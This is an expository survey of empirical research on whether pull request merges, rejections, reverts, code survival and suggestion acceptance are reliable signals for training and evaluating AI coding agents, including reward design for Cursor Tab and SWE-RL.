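In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked how often a rejection means that the agent failed. They started with 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. They describe the remaining 9,799 as human-reviewed, although people had closed some of these without commenting. They then read 717 pull requests, 353 rejected and 364 merged. Two people independently classified each one using the comments, the test results and how it was closed.

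| Cause of rejection | Number | Share | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | 126 | 35.7% | Failing tests, or a reviewer's comment that the change doesn't work |
| Workflow | 110 | 31.2% | A duplicate, a newer replacement, inactivity or a trial run |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% | Closure without comment |

Suppose a company trains a model on these records and labels every rejection as bad work. 31% of those labels would be wrong if all 117 unexplained rejections were agent failures, and 64% if none were. The range is 17% to 52% for Codex and 45% to 76% for Devin, so under either assumption the error rate would differ between agents.

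Inactivity explains much of the problem with Devin. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and another 109 from people. About a third of Devin's had been closed for inactivity, and Devin can close its own requests after a week without activity. Other rejected requests were never meant to be merged. One author wrote that theirs was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Lowering the reward for the code in such cases would not help the model learn to write better code.

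Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69% of the rejections of agents' pull requests, about twice the share in Peralta and colleagues' sample. One likely reason is that Nakashima's team relied on the review discussion, while Peralta's also used test results. Rejections of people's own pull requests were unexplained almost as often (62%), so a missing explanation isn't a sign that reviewers are especially dismissive of AI.

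A bug fix either works or doesn't, but its rejection often doesn't show which. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude for *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, and found no clear reason for 49.3% of the rejections. Another 17.3% were closed for inactivity, and in 7.5% the agent had broken down or become unreachable. Only 6.9% were closed because automated checks failed, and 5.6% because the fix was wrong or incomplete. Some of the failed checks were caused by the infrastructure that runs the tests, not by the agent.

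A company that kept only the rejections with visible evidence of a technical failure would lose nearly two-thirds of the negative examples in Peralta's sample, probably including some where a maintainer glanced at poor code and closed the pull request without explaining. Nakashima and colleagues tried a simpler filter, which removes pull requests that their own authors closed within seven days. Its precision and recall, averaged over explained and unexplained rejections, were both about 69%, so it would help but leave many errors.

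Review comments are often more useful than the outcome of a pull request. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function the agent could have used. A model could use such a comment to learn what to do differently, which it could not learn from the closure alone.

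### Help before the merge, and problems after it

Merges are also uncertain labels, because reviewers sometimes help with the code. In Peralta's sample of 364 merged pull requests, 56 (15.4%) showed visible help from a reviewer. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer added commits. No such help was visible in 79.1% of the sample, and the rest were unclear. Reviewers helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merges but only one of Codex's 167. Copilot's higher rate may reflect stricter projects as much as weaker code.

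*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found more revision in a sample of pull requests made with Claude Code. Of the 475 that projects merged, 214 (45.1%) had changed between submission and merge, most often to fix bugs. The study probably found more revision because it counted every change, even those by the developer who launched the agent. If a company credits the agent with the final code, it rewards the agent for repairs that other people may have made. Keeping the first version as well would at least show how much changed.

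Some merged changes also don't work as described. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. They also reran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and the claim held for only six. The two samples were small, and the researchers chose and tested them differently, but the contrast suggests that a merge is some evidence that a fix works. Performance is also unusually hard to review, because reviewers can't see a program's speed by reading its code.

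### When the tests pass but the maintainer objects

Automated tests give more consistent results than maintainers, but they check fewer things. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of code changes) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it.

In March, METR (2026) reported a study in which four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Of the AI-written patches, 265 had passed the grader's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

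The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches on this second review. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate with this adjustment and about 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

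The maintainers objected to the style or quality of the code in some patches. Other patches broke something else or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem.

The 68% figure suggests that a single merge or rejection is a noisy label for training, even when a maintainer has reviewed the code carefully, because the same decision came out differently for almost a third of human patches. The maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to acceptance, so most disagreements were probably about finishing touches. They were also reviewing old problems without the project's usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious.

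The 24-point gap doesn't show that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may not apply to the stronger models released since.

More recent evidence from company projects is encouraging. Gupta (2026), in *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, analysed pull requests from customers of Greptile, an AI code review company he co-founded. In April 2026, agents' merged pull requests had gone through an average of 2.1 to 2.5 rounds of review, depending on the agent, compared with 2.2 for people's. This suggests that agents' successful work needed about as much revision as people's, but the figures exclude rejected pull requests, so they don't show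 how often agents' work was accepted.

### How merged changes and tests become rewards

Training a coding agent by reinforcement learning requires many tasks whose results software can score automatically, and old pull requests are a good source. Researchers take a merged change that has tests, restore the project to its state before the change, and ask the agent to solve the problem again. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, stores the following for each task:

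- a description of the problem
- the patch that the project merged
- tests that failed before the change and should now pass
- tests that passed before and should still pass.

In the simplest scheme, the agent receives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSWE, an open-source agent, learned from verified task completion alone. It also reports that Qwen3-Coder's developers ran 20,000 environments in parallel to train the model on the results of running code.

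In this method, the earlier merge supplies the task and often the tests, but no maintainer reviews the agent's new patch. The agent can therefore get full reward for code that METR's maintainers would have rejected, and it gets no reward for a valid patch that the tests wrongly reject.

Running a large project's tests thousands of times takes a lot of computation. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes similarity to a known solution as a substitute that takes less. *SWE-RL* (2025), from Meta, uses this approach. It compares the text of the model's patch with that of the merged patch and gives a reward between 0 and 1, without running either patch.

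Recall the function that averages a list of numbers and fails if the list is empty. Suppose the project wants it to return 0 in that case, and merged a patch that adds the line `if not numbers: return 0`. The model could propose any of these:

| Model's patch | Does it work? | Similarity to the merged patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `if not numbers: return 0` | Yes | 1 |
| Adds `if not numbers: return 1` | No | Almost 1 |
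| Changes the last line to `return sum(numbers) / max(len(numbers), 1)` | Yes | Much lower |

The last patch is correct because it divides by 1 when the list is empty, but it shares little text with the merged patch. The wrong patch gets nearly the full reward because it differs from the merged patch by only one character. Google's ExactMatch measure for Smart Compose was similarly too strict.

Similarity can still be useful during training, because a patch that resembles the merged one has probably changed the right part of the program. *SWE-RL* also tested a stricter reward of 1 for an exact copy of the merged patch and 0 for anything else. The model almost never reproduced a patch exactly, so the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and the model repaired code less well than one trained with partial credit for similarity.

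*Satori-SWE* (2025) had less success using text matching as a reward. That reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. Scores from a separate model trained to evaluate patches were a more effective reward, though they led to more syntax errors.

Masud and colleagues recommend using tests as the main reward wherever possible and adding other measures to support them. They describe a method, Posterior-GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests. Developers could treat maintainers' preferences the same way, giving a well-written patch extra reward only if it works. This would address some of the objections in METR's study.

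Code changes can also be used to fine-tune a model by imitation, without a reward. For this purpose, *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected changes that agents and people had written together.

### Reverts and later fixes

Two studies found very different revert rates. A revert might seem the clearest sign of a bad merge, because someone took the trouble to undo it.

| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Reverted (Gupta) |
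|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 0.12% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.18% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 0.34% |
| People | 11.5% | 0.27% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | not reported |
| Devin | 14.5% | 0.35% |

The revert rate for people is more than 40 times higher in Kraishan's study than in Gupta's. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. Some of those commits may have undone somebody else's work. Gupta identified reverts by the branch names that GitHub creates when someone reverts a pull request automatically. This method links each revert to its original but misses changes that people undo by hand. Gupta's figures also cover a single month in spring 2026, while Kraishan's cover pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

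Codex had the lowest rate and Devin the highest in both studies. In Kraishan's data, only these two agents' rates differed significantly from people's. Neither study assigned tasks to agents at random, so Codex's rate may be lowest because it received safer work.

If Gupta's rates are more accurate, reverts are too rare to help with most decisions about a model. A company would need more than 40,000 merged pull requests from each of two agent versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revert rates of 0.18% and 0.27% at the 5% significance level. Reverts can also come weeks after the merge, and Cursor updates its agent so often that it may well have replaced the model that wrote the code by then. This limits the value of reverts for training on live feedback.

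A revert doesn't always mean that the code was faulty. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because redesigns and routine maintenance can also cause them. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, examined 500 reverting commits in agents' pull requests and attributed 22% to code that didn't work correctly. They attributed about as many to side effects or needlessly elaborate solutions, and 18% to poor code quality. These are still useful criticisms, but a training signal that records only the revert doesn't distinguish between them.

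Projects often repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. After 22.9% of them, the project merged a bug fix that touched at least one of the same files. The researchers used a language model, checked against human judgments, to decide whether each fix corrected the original change. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that did. Counting any later fix to the same file as a failure would therefore be wrong about four times in five.

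Confirmed fixes are still far more common than the reverts in Gupta's data, and half of the fixes made within 30 days of merging came in the first week. In the same projects and period, the odds that a merged pull request would need a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people.

Agents can also rank differently by fixes than by reverts. Codex had the lowest revert rate in both studies, but 5.5% of its merges needed a confirmed fix, compared with 3.7% of Devin's. Projects may repair small faults and revert large ones, or the two agents may have worked in projects with different habits. Researchers disagree about how long agents' merged code lasts, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to choices such as which files researchers count and how long they track them.

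## Quality, security and lifespan of accepted code

A revert or a confirmed fix applies to a whole pull request, and most pull requests get neither. Some researchers therefore follow each line after the merge and record when someone first changes or deletes it. If agents wrote worse code than people, one might expect projects to replace the agents' code sooner. Security needs separate tests, because a vulnerable line can work as intended for years.

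### Churn, survival and hazard ratios

Churn is the rewriting or deletion of code soon after it was added, but researchers define "soon" differently. GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, uses two weeks. Kraishan counts the commits that touch a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days, for every 100 lines in the pull request. By that measure, median churn was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Most of this gap is probably because Claude Code's pull requests are larger. With two later commits, a pull request of 495 lines, Claude Code's median, would score 0.4, and one of 52 lines, the median for people, would score 3.8. Kraishan found a negligible difference in the number of later commits before dividing by size.

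Survival studies measure how long a line of code lasts before a later commit changes or deletes it. They resemble the ten-minute persistence checks in the Copilot survey, but they start at the merge and run for months. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers know only that a line merged in July and untouched in December lasted at least five months. Statisticians call such lines censored, and survival methods can include them in the analysis without guessing when they will change.

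Researchers usually compare two groups using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a line unchanged until today will change today. If people change 2 of every 1,000 untouched human-written lines and 3 of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines each day, the hazard ratio for agents' code is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. After 100 days, about 82% of the human lines and 74% of the agent lines would remain unchanged. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means that the data are compatible with no difference.

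Code can last a long time without being good. Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers fails when the list is empty, but the only page that uses it is an old one that always has numbers to average. The fault may stay there for years, and every line of the function will count as surviving. Someone else writes a correct version for a busy part of the product. A month later, customers ask for weighted averages and a colleague rewrites it, so the correct version doesn't count as surviving.

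Researchers try to deal with this by classifying why each line changed. A corrective change fixes a fault, while other changes add features, tidy the code or adapt it to new software. The classification usually relies on commit messages, which are often vague.

### Conflicting studies

The first warning came from GitClear, whose chief executive, Harding (2024), analysed about 153 million lines changed between 2020 and 2023 and reported that churn was rising as AI assistants spread. GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) again found more short-term churn, and also more duplicated code. The company's research summary, *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, adds that the share of moved code, a sign that programmers are reorganising and reusing existing code, fell from 25% in 2021 to below 10%.

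These two reports could not identify which lines AI had written. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that GitClear compared the periods before and after Copilot because it lacked a better signal. Other changes in the software industry over those years could have contributed to the trend.

A later GitClear report, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), used direct records of AI use from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code to compare 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, while non-users churned 9. Regular users also produced 4.2 times as much by GitClear's measures, so their churn relative to output was about 2.2 times that of non-users.

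Harding warns that heavy users are more likely to be senior and to work at start-ups, and that they use AI most in their busiest weeks. Regular users' output had risen by only about 25% from a year earlier, so most of the fourfold gap in output seems to come from differences in who uses AI. The gap in churn may have the same explanation. Churn also has causes unrelated to bad code, such as a company's indecision about what its product should do.

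Coding agents leave traces such as account names and co-author lines, so academic studies have been able to examine their code specifically. Popescu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the lines added by a commit were still unchanged up to three weeks later. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, they found that people's commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than those of any of the five agents they studied.

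Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines merged into 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within the same project, they found no clear difference in survival between agents' and people's lines (hazard ratio for agents' lines 1.11, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw counts, 75.8% of agents' lines survived, against 65.6% of people's, but agents' lines were younger on average, so projects had less time to change them.

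The reasons for the changes did differ. Projects made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate for people's lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a small absolute difference of 13 lines per thousand.

Sawada and colleagues (2026) followed whole files and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that projects most often modified files written by agents to extend features, and files written by people to fix bugs. Xia and Miller also cite research by He and colleagues that measured quality by means other than lifespan. It found that adopting Cursor in 807 projects sped up development for a while but led to a lasting increase in the code's complexity and in warnings from automated checkers.

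### The same code in 88 analyses

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects in the AIDev dataset. They found that lines written by agents lasted longer than lines written by people in the same project (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was statistically significant only when they gave every pull request equal weight, regardless of size. They therefore set out to test how much such results depend on the method.

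In November 2026 the three researchers published the result, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which analyses the same code in 88 ways. The analyses combine different answers to five questions:

- how to recognise a line after the file around it has changed
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, pull requests or blocks of adjacent lines
- which edits count as a change
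- whether to compare agents with people across all projects or only within the same project.

The projects had merged all the code before August 2025, and the researchers followed it until the end of that year. They separated agents that a developer supervises (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) from Devin, whose maker describes it as an autonomous software engineer. Each row of the table covers 22 analyses.

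| Code from | Compared with people's code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | Across all projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents | Within the same project | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | Across all projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within the same project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

With so many analyses, some will show a difference by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Shuffled labels rarely produced as many "lasts longer" results as the real labels did for supervised agents (*p* = 0.008 for both comparisons), and 42 of the 44 hazard ratios for these agents were below 1. This is fairly good evidence that supervised agents' code lasts longer, but it comes mainly from Copilot. In the same projects, Copilot's lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65, while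 the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1.

For Devin, the result depends on how researchers calculate uncertainty. When they treated lines from the same project as related, as the table does, 3 of the 22 comparisons across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner. That number rose to 15 when they treated every line as independent.

Treating lines as independent is hard to defend. If a team reformats a folder of 10,000 lines, one decision ends the life of all of them, and counting it as 10,000 separate observations makes the result look far too certain. In one analysis comparing Devin's code with people's code, the hazard ratio was 0.90 with either method, but the interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when they were treated as related. The narrow interval makes it look certain that Devin's code lasts longer, but the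 wide one is consistent with projects changing it at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the rate of people's code.

Only 31 projects had code from both Devin and people, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. The 22 within-project results of "no clear difference" therefore don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's.

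### Choices that change the answer

The next most important choice for Devin is what to count. One pull request supplied 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of Devin's code in the study, and only 4.8% of those lines were later changed. Counting each line once gives a hazard ratio of 0.90, which mostly reflects that pull request and a few other very large ones. Counting each pull request once gives 1.19, and counting each block of adjacent lines once gives 1.56.

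Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone soon reformats, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The project has then changed 91% of the added lines but 1% of the pull requests. Either figure can be useful, but a team needs the second to know how a typical contribution fares.

Requiring a long observation period can also distort the sample. When the researchers kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's line-level hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio rose because this rule excluded newer pull requests, including the giant one, not because of the extra months. The ratio was almost the same when the researchers followed the remaining code for only five months.

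Some methods also record changes that never happened. For example, if a tool identifies a line only by its number, inserting a line above line 40 moves it to line 41, and the tool reports a change. In a hand-checked sample, only 35.9% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that tracks lines as they move.

Counting files that nobody writes by hand causes a different error. Projects often store copies of other people's software, or files that a program generates and replaces as a whole. In this dataset, 96% of such lines were in people's pull requests, most of them in one file. Including them raised the measured rate of change for human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made agents' code look far more durable by comparison.

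Edits to a line's content may be unimportant, and almost 19% of them changed only whitespace. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines, 111 of them without changing the code's structure. Counting only structural changes excludes such edits. By that measure, supervised agents' lines had a statistically significant hazard ratio of 0.72 within projects, while the ratio for all changes was 0.81 and not significant.

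*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a problem with counting only deletions. If researchers observe a project for ten years and someone rewrites a line in the second year, the original line still counts as surviving for eight more years, although it no longer exists.

It is harder to determine why code was changed than to detect the change. The commit that restyled Devin's code had a message beginning with "fix:", so keyword rules classified it as corrective, while two of three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code. The models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and much better than the keyword rules' labels did. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about one in four commits that changed this code fixed a defect, both for code written by agents and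 for code written by people.

The researchers also applied the designs of five earlier studies to their own data, as closely as they could.

| Study | Its own finding | Same design on the new data | What a different choice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Agents' lines change at a similar rate (1.11), with more corrective changes (1.49) | Similar rate (0.92) | The corrective ratio is 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language models, neither significant |
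| Popescu and colleagues | People's lines outlast those of every agent | True of Claude Code and Devin, but not of Codex or Copilot | Within projects, only Copilot differs, and its lines last longer |
| Kraishan | Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor churn less than people | Agrees for Copilot | After allowing for the project, no agent differs |
| Sawada and colleagues | People do about 83% of the maintenance on agents' files | 88% | The share depends on the unit and the time window |
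| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents' pull requests need confirmed fixes more often | Not comparable, because the new data cover all changes | Projects changed more of Devin's pull requests than people's overall (52% against 46%), but fewer in projects that had both |

These reruns don't refute the original studies, which used other projects and periods. Xia and Miller's finding of more bug fixes in agents' code could be right for their 182 projects, and they reported very high agreement between their labels and a person's on 100 commits. But the finding is less certain than a ratio of 1.49 suggests, since the direction of the result can depend on who or what classifies the commit messages.

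The last two rows cover different kinds of change, so they may not conflict over who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent made about 70% of the confirmed fixes. The new data include every kind of later change, and people made 88% of those commits. Devin typically changed its own code within three days of the merge. In 14 of 20 such cases that the researchers read, Devin was continuing the same work or a series of similar pull requests, so the change didn't indicate that anyone had found the first version inadequate.

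The authorship labels are also uncertain. In an audit by Rahman and colleagues, agents had made substantial changes in 89% of the pull requests attributed to them. In the later study, an estimated 5.5% of the pull requests labeled human showed signs of AI that the dataset had missed. Programmers may also have used autocomplete without leaving a trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

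### Security of assisted code

Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of Copilot on programming scenarios chosen for their security risk. Kraishan cites their finding that about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. Because the scenarios were chosen for risk, the figure doesn't show how often ordinary suggestions were unsafe.

Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. If programmers in general react this way, they will accept vulnerable suggestions without hesitation, and the log will record those acceptances as successes. Other early studies were less alarming. Sandoval and colleagues' user study partly conflicted with Perry's, and Asare and colleagues found that Copilot was not demonstrably more prone than people to introducing vulnerabilities. All these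 studies used models that are now several generations old.

Kraishan (2026) searched 8,933 pull requests by agents and people in real projects, from December 2024 to July 2025, for eight kinds of "security smell", a pattern that often leads to a vulnerability. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents were less likely than people to write passwords or other credentials directly into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and to use commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%).

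The share of pull requests with a smell varied widely by agent, from 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for Codex to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were much longer, so each had more code that could contain a smell. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

Xia and Miller found slightly worse results for agents than for people. They ran an automated security checker on the files in each commit before and after the change, and counted the new warnings. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people overall and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. Per line changed in the files that list outside software packages, agents also added 1.10 times as many packages with known vulnerabilities as people did.

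The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kraishan's main figure is the share of pull requests with weaknesses and Xia and Miller's is the number of weaknesses per line. For example, three of 100 agent pull requests might contain four weaknesses each, while five of 100 equally long human ones contain one each. Agents would then have fewer affected pull requests (3% against 5%) but more than twice as many weaknesses in the same amount of code (12 against 5). The studies also used different checkers and covered different periods, and Kraishan included pull requests that projects hadn't merged.

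Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit the weaknesses it counted, and neither covers models released since May 2026. For the agents they cover, the evidence suggests that the code these agents wrote in real projects was about as secure as human-written code or somewhat less secure, a much smaller problem than the 40% figure from Copilot's early days implies.

### What persistence adds to acceptance

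The survival studies cover only accepted code, because rejected code has no lifespan to measure. They therefore can't show how well maintainers judge code, but they do show that maintainers accept some faulty code from both people and agents.

Xia and Miller found that the hazard ratio for agents' code was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is weak support for the idea that an acceptance means less when nobody has looked at the code, because the result was barely significant and projects that skip review may rewrite agents' code more often for other reasons.

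How long accepted code lasts can reveal faults that no one could have recorded at acceptance because they appear only when people use the code. To use this as feedback, a company has to separate the commits that fix a defect, roughly one in four, from the rest.

The length of follow-up also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, agents' and people's lines changed at almost the same rate in the first two weeks (hazard ratio 1.01), but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65. A check that ended after two weeks, like GitClear's measure of churn, would have missed the difference. However, the supervised agents' pull requests were newer than people's, so part of the later gap may come from what the projects were doing at the time.

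Persistence is least useful for judging security, because a weakness can remain harmless until someone attacks it. Xia and Miller found that security fixes changed agents' lines at 1.20 times the rate for people's lines (interval 0.82 to 1.75). This estimate is too imprecise to show whether projects were finding the additional high-severity weaknesses in agents' code. A password that an agent writes into a file may stay there for years, and that line will count as a success in both the acceptance and survival records.

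## Training a model on accepted and rejected suggestions

Users usually accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, whereas reverts and bug fixes can take weeks to appear. A popular assistant can record millions of acceptances and rejections a day. Companies use them to train small models that hide weak suggestions and, increasingly, the model that writes the suggestions.

### Filters that predict acceptance

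In 2022, Thakkar found a filter in Copilot that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. The filter was a logistic regression, which multiplied each of its 11 inputs by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 100%. It is unclear what GitHub trained the filter to predict, but Jackson and colleagues at Cursor guess that it predicted the chance of acceptance.

A filter that runs before the language model saves the computation needed to generate a suggestion, but it has to decide without using the suggestion's content. Mozannar and colleagues therefore proposed two stages. A first model decides from the code and recent history when these are enough for a confident decision. For example, someone who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row will probably reject the next one, whatever it contains. If the first model can't decide confidently, Copilot generates the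 suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it.

They tested the filter on records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. They had accepted the other 5%, which make up 1.25% of all suggestions. If programmers accept about 27% of the suggestions they see, as in the 2022 Copilot survey, the filter would have hidden roughly one in 20 of the suggestions they accepted.

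*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* describes a filter trained on 2,318 suggestions, of which developers accepted only 426. A filter that hid every suggestion would have been right 82% of the time. The researchers weighted accepted and rejected suggestions differently in training, and judged the filter by how many poor suggestions it prevented without losing many good ones.

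JetBrains' trigger and filter both use gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. The filter uses the trigger's 120 inputs plus a few hundred more that describe the code sent to the model, the model's run and the suggestion.

Before the live tests, de Moor and colleagues compared these classifiers with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which could also read the user's code. The test data contained about 28,000 completions from 98 users. At some settings the transformer blocked more requests while losing fewer of the characters users had accepted, but the boosted trees raised the acceptance rate more. JetBrains chose the trees for live use because they are faster and don't require training on users' code, which a transformer might memorise and reveal.

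| Live change | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Explicit cancellations per suggestion shown | −36.7% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −35.0% (n.s.) | −4.5% |
| Share of code from completion | −9.6% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) | −2.4% |

Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The trigger's test had about 3,500 users, many more than the filter's tests, so it could detect much smaller changes. It also ran with the filter already on, which left less room for improvement. De Moor and colleagues had set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated fell by only 13.8%. They attribute this to users behaving differently once fewer suggestions appeared, which created more opportunities to offer one, and tests on old logs can't detect such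 a reaction.

*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two likely reasons for a rejection: the model could not produce a good suggestion, or the user didn't want one at that moment. In either case, a filter can only hide the suggestion, while training the language model could also improve what it suggests.

### The reward for Cursor Tab

Cursor chose to train its Tab model to avoid producing bad suggestions in the first place. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

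0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its average reward will stay silent below that point.

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward if shown | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 0.15 | Show |
| 60% | 0.35 | Show |

The same method works for any threshold *t*. If an acceptance earns 1 − *t* and a rejection earns −*t*, the expected reward is *p* − *t*. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many rejections one acceptance is worth, such as three for a threshold of 25% or nine for 10%.

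Cursor describes this as targeting a particular acceptance rate, but the threshold is a minimum for each suggestion, so the overall rate should be higher. If half the suggestions shown have a 30% chance of acceptance and half have a 60% chance, users will accept 45% of them.

The 25% is only an example, and Mozannar and colleagues show why no single figure suits every suggestion. They assume that the aim is to save time, and derive this minimum chance of acceptance:

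minimum = (time to check + time spent waiting) ÷ (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears immediately and takes 3 seconds to check. Writing the code would take 20 seconds, and editing the accepted suggestion would take 8, so accepting it saves 12 seconds. The minimum chance of acceptance that justifies showing it is therefore 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If the suggestion needed 14 seconds of editing, the minimum would be 50%. In practice, companies can't calculate the minimum this precisely. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict.

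The simple reward also ignores a suggestion's length. A closing bracket with a 90% chance of acceptance would get an average reward of 0.65, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance would get 0.25, so training would favour the bracket. Mozannar and colleagues found a similar problem when they used predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, because it could rank code fragments above complete pieces. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code, but Cursor has not published the formula.

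### How the policy gradient works

The reward says which outcomes are good, but training also needs a way to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Cursor uses a policy gradient, which in its basic form is

∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here θ is the model's parameters and *J* is the average reward. The state *s* is the user's current code, and the action *a* is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The model takes that action with probability π(*a* | *s*) and receives the reward *R*. The symbol ∇ means the change in the parameters that would increase a quantity fastest, and E means an average over many cases.

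Cursor lets the model make somewhat random choices and records what users do. For each action, the training software calculates which change to the parameters would make that action more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely in similar situations, and rejected ones become less likely. Under the example rewards, a rejection is weighted one-third as heavily as an acceptance.

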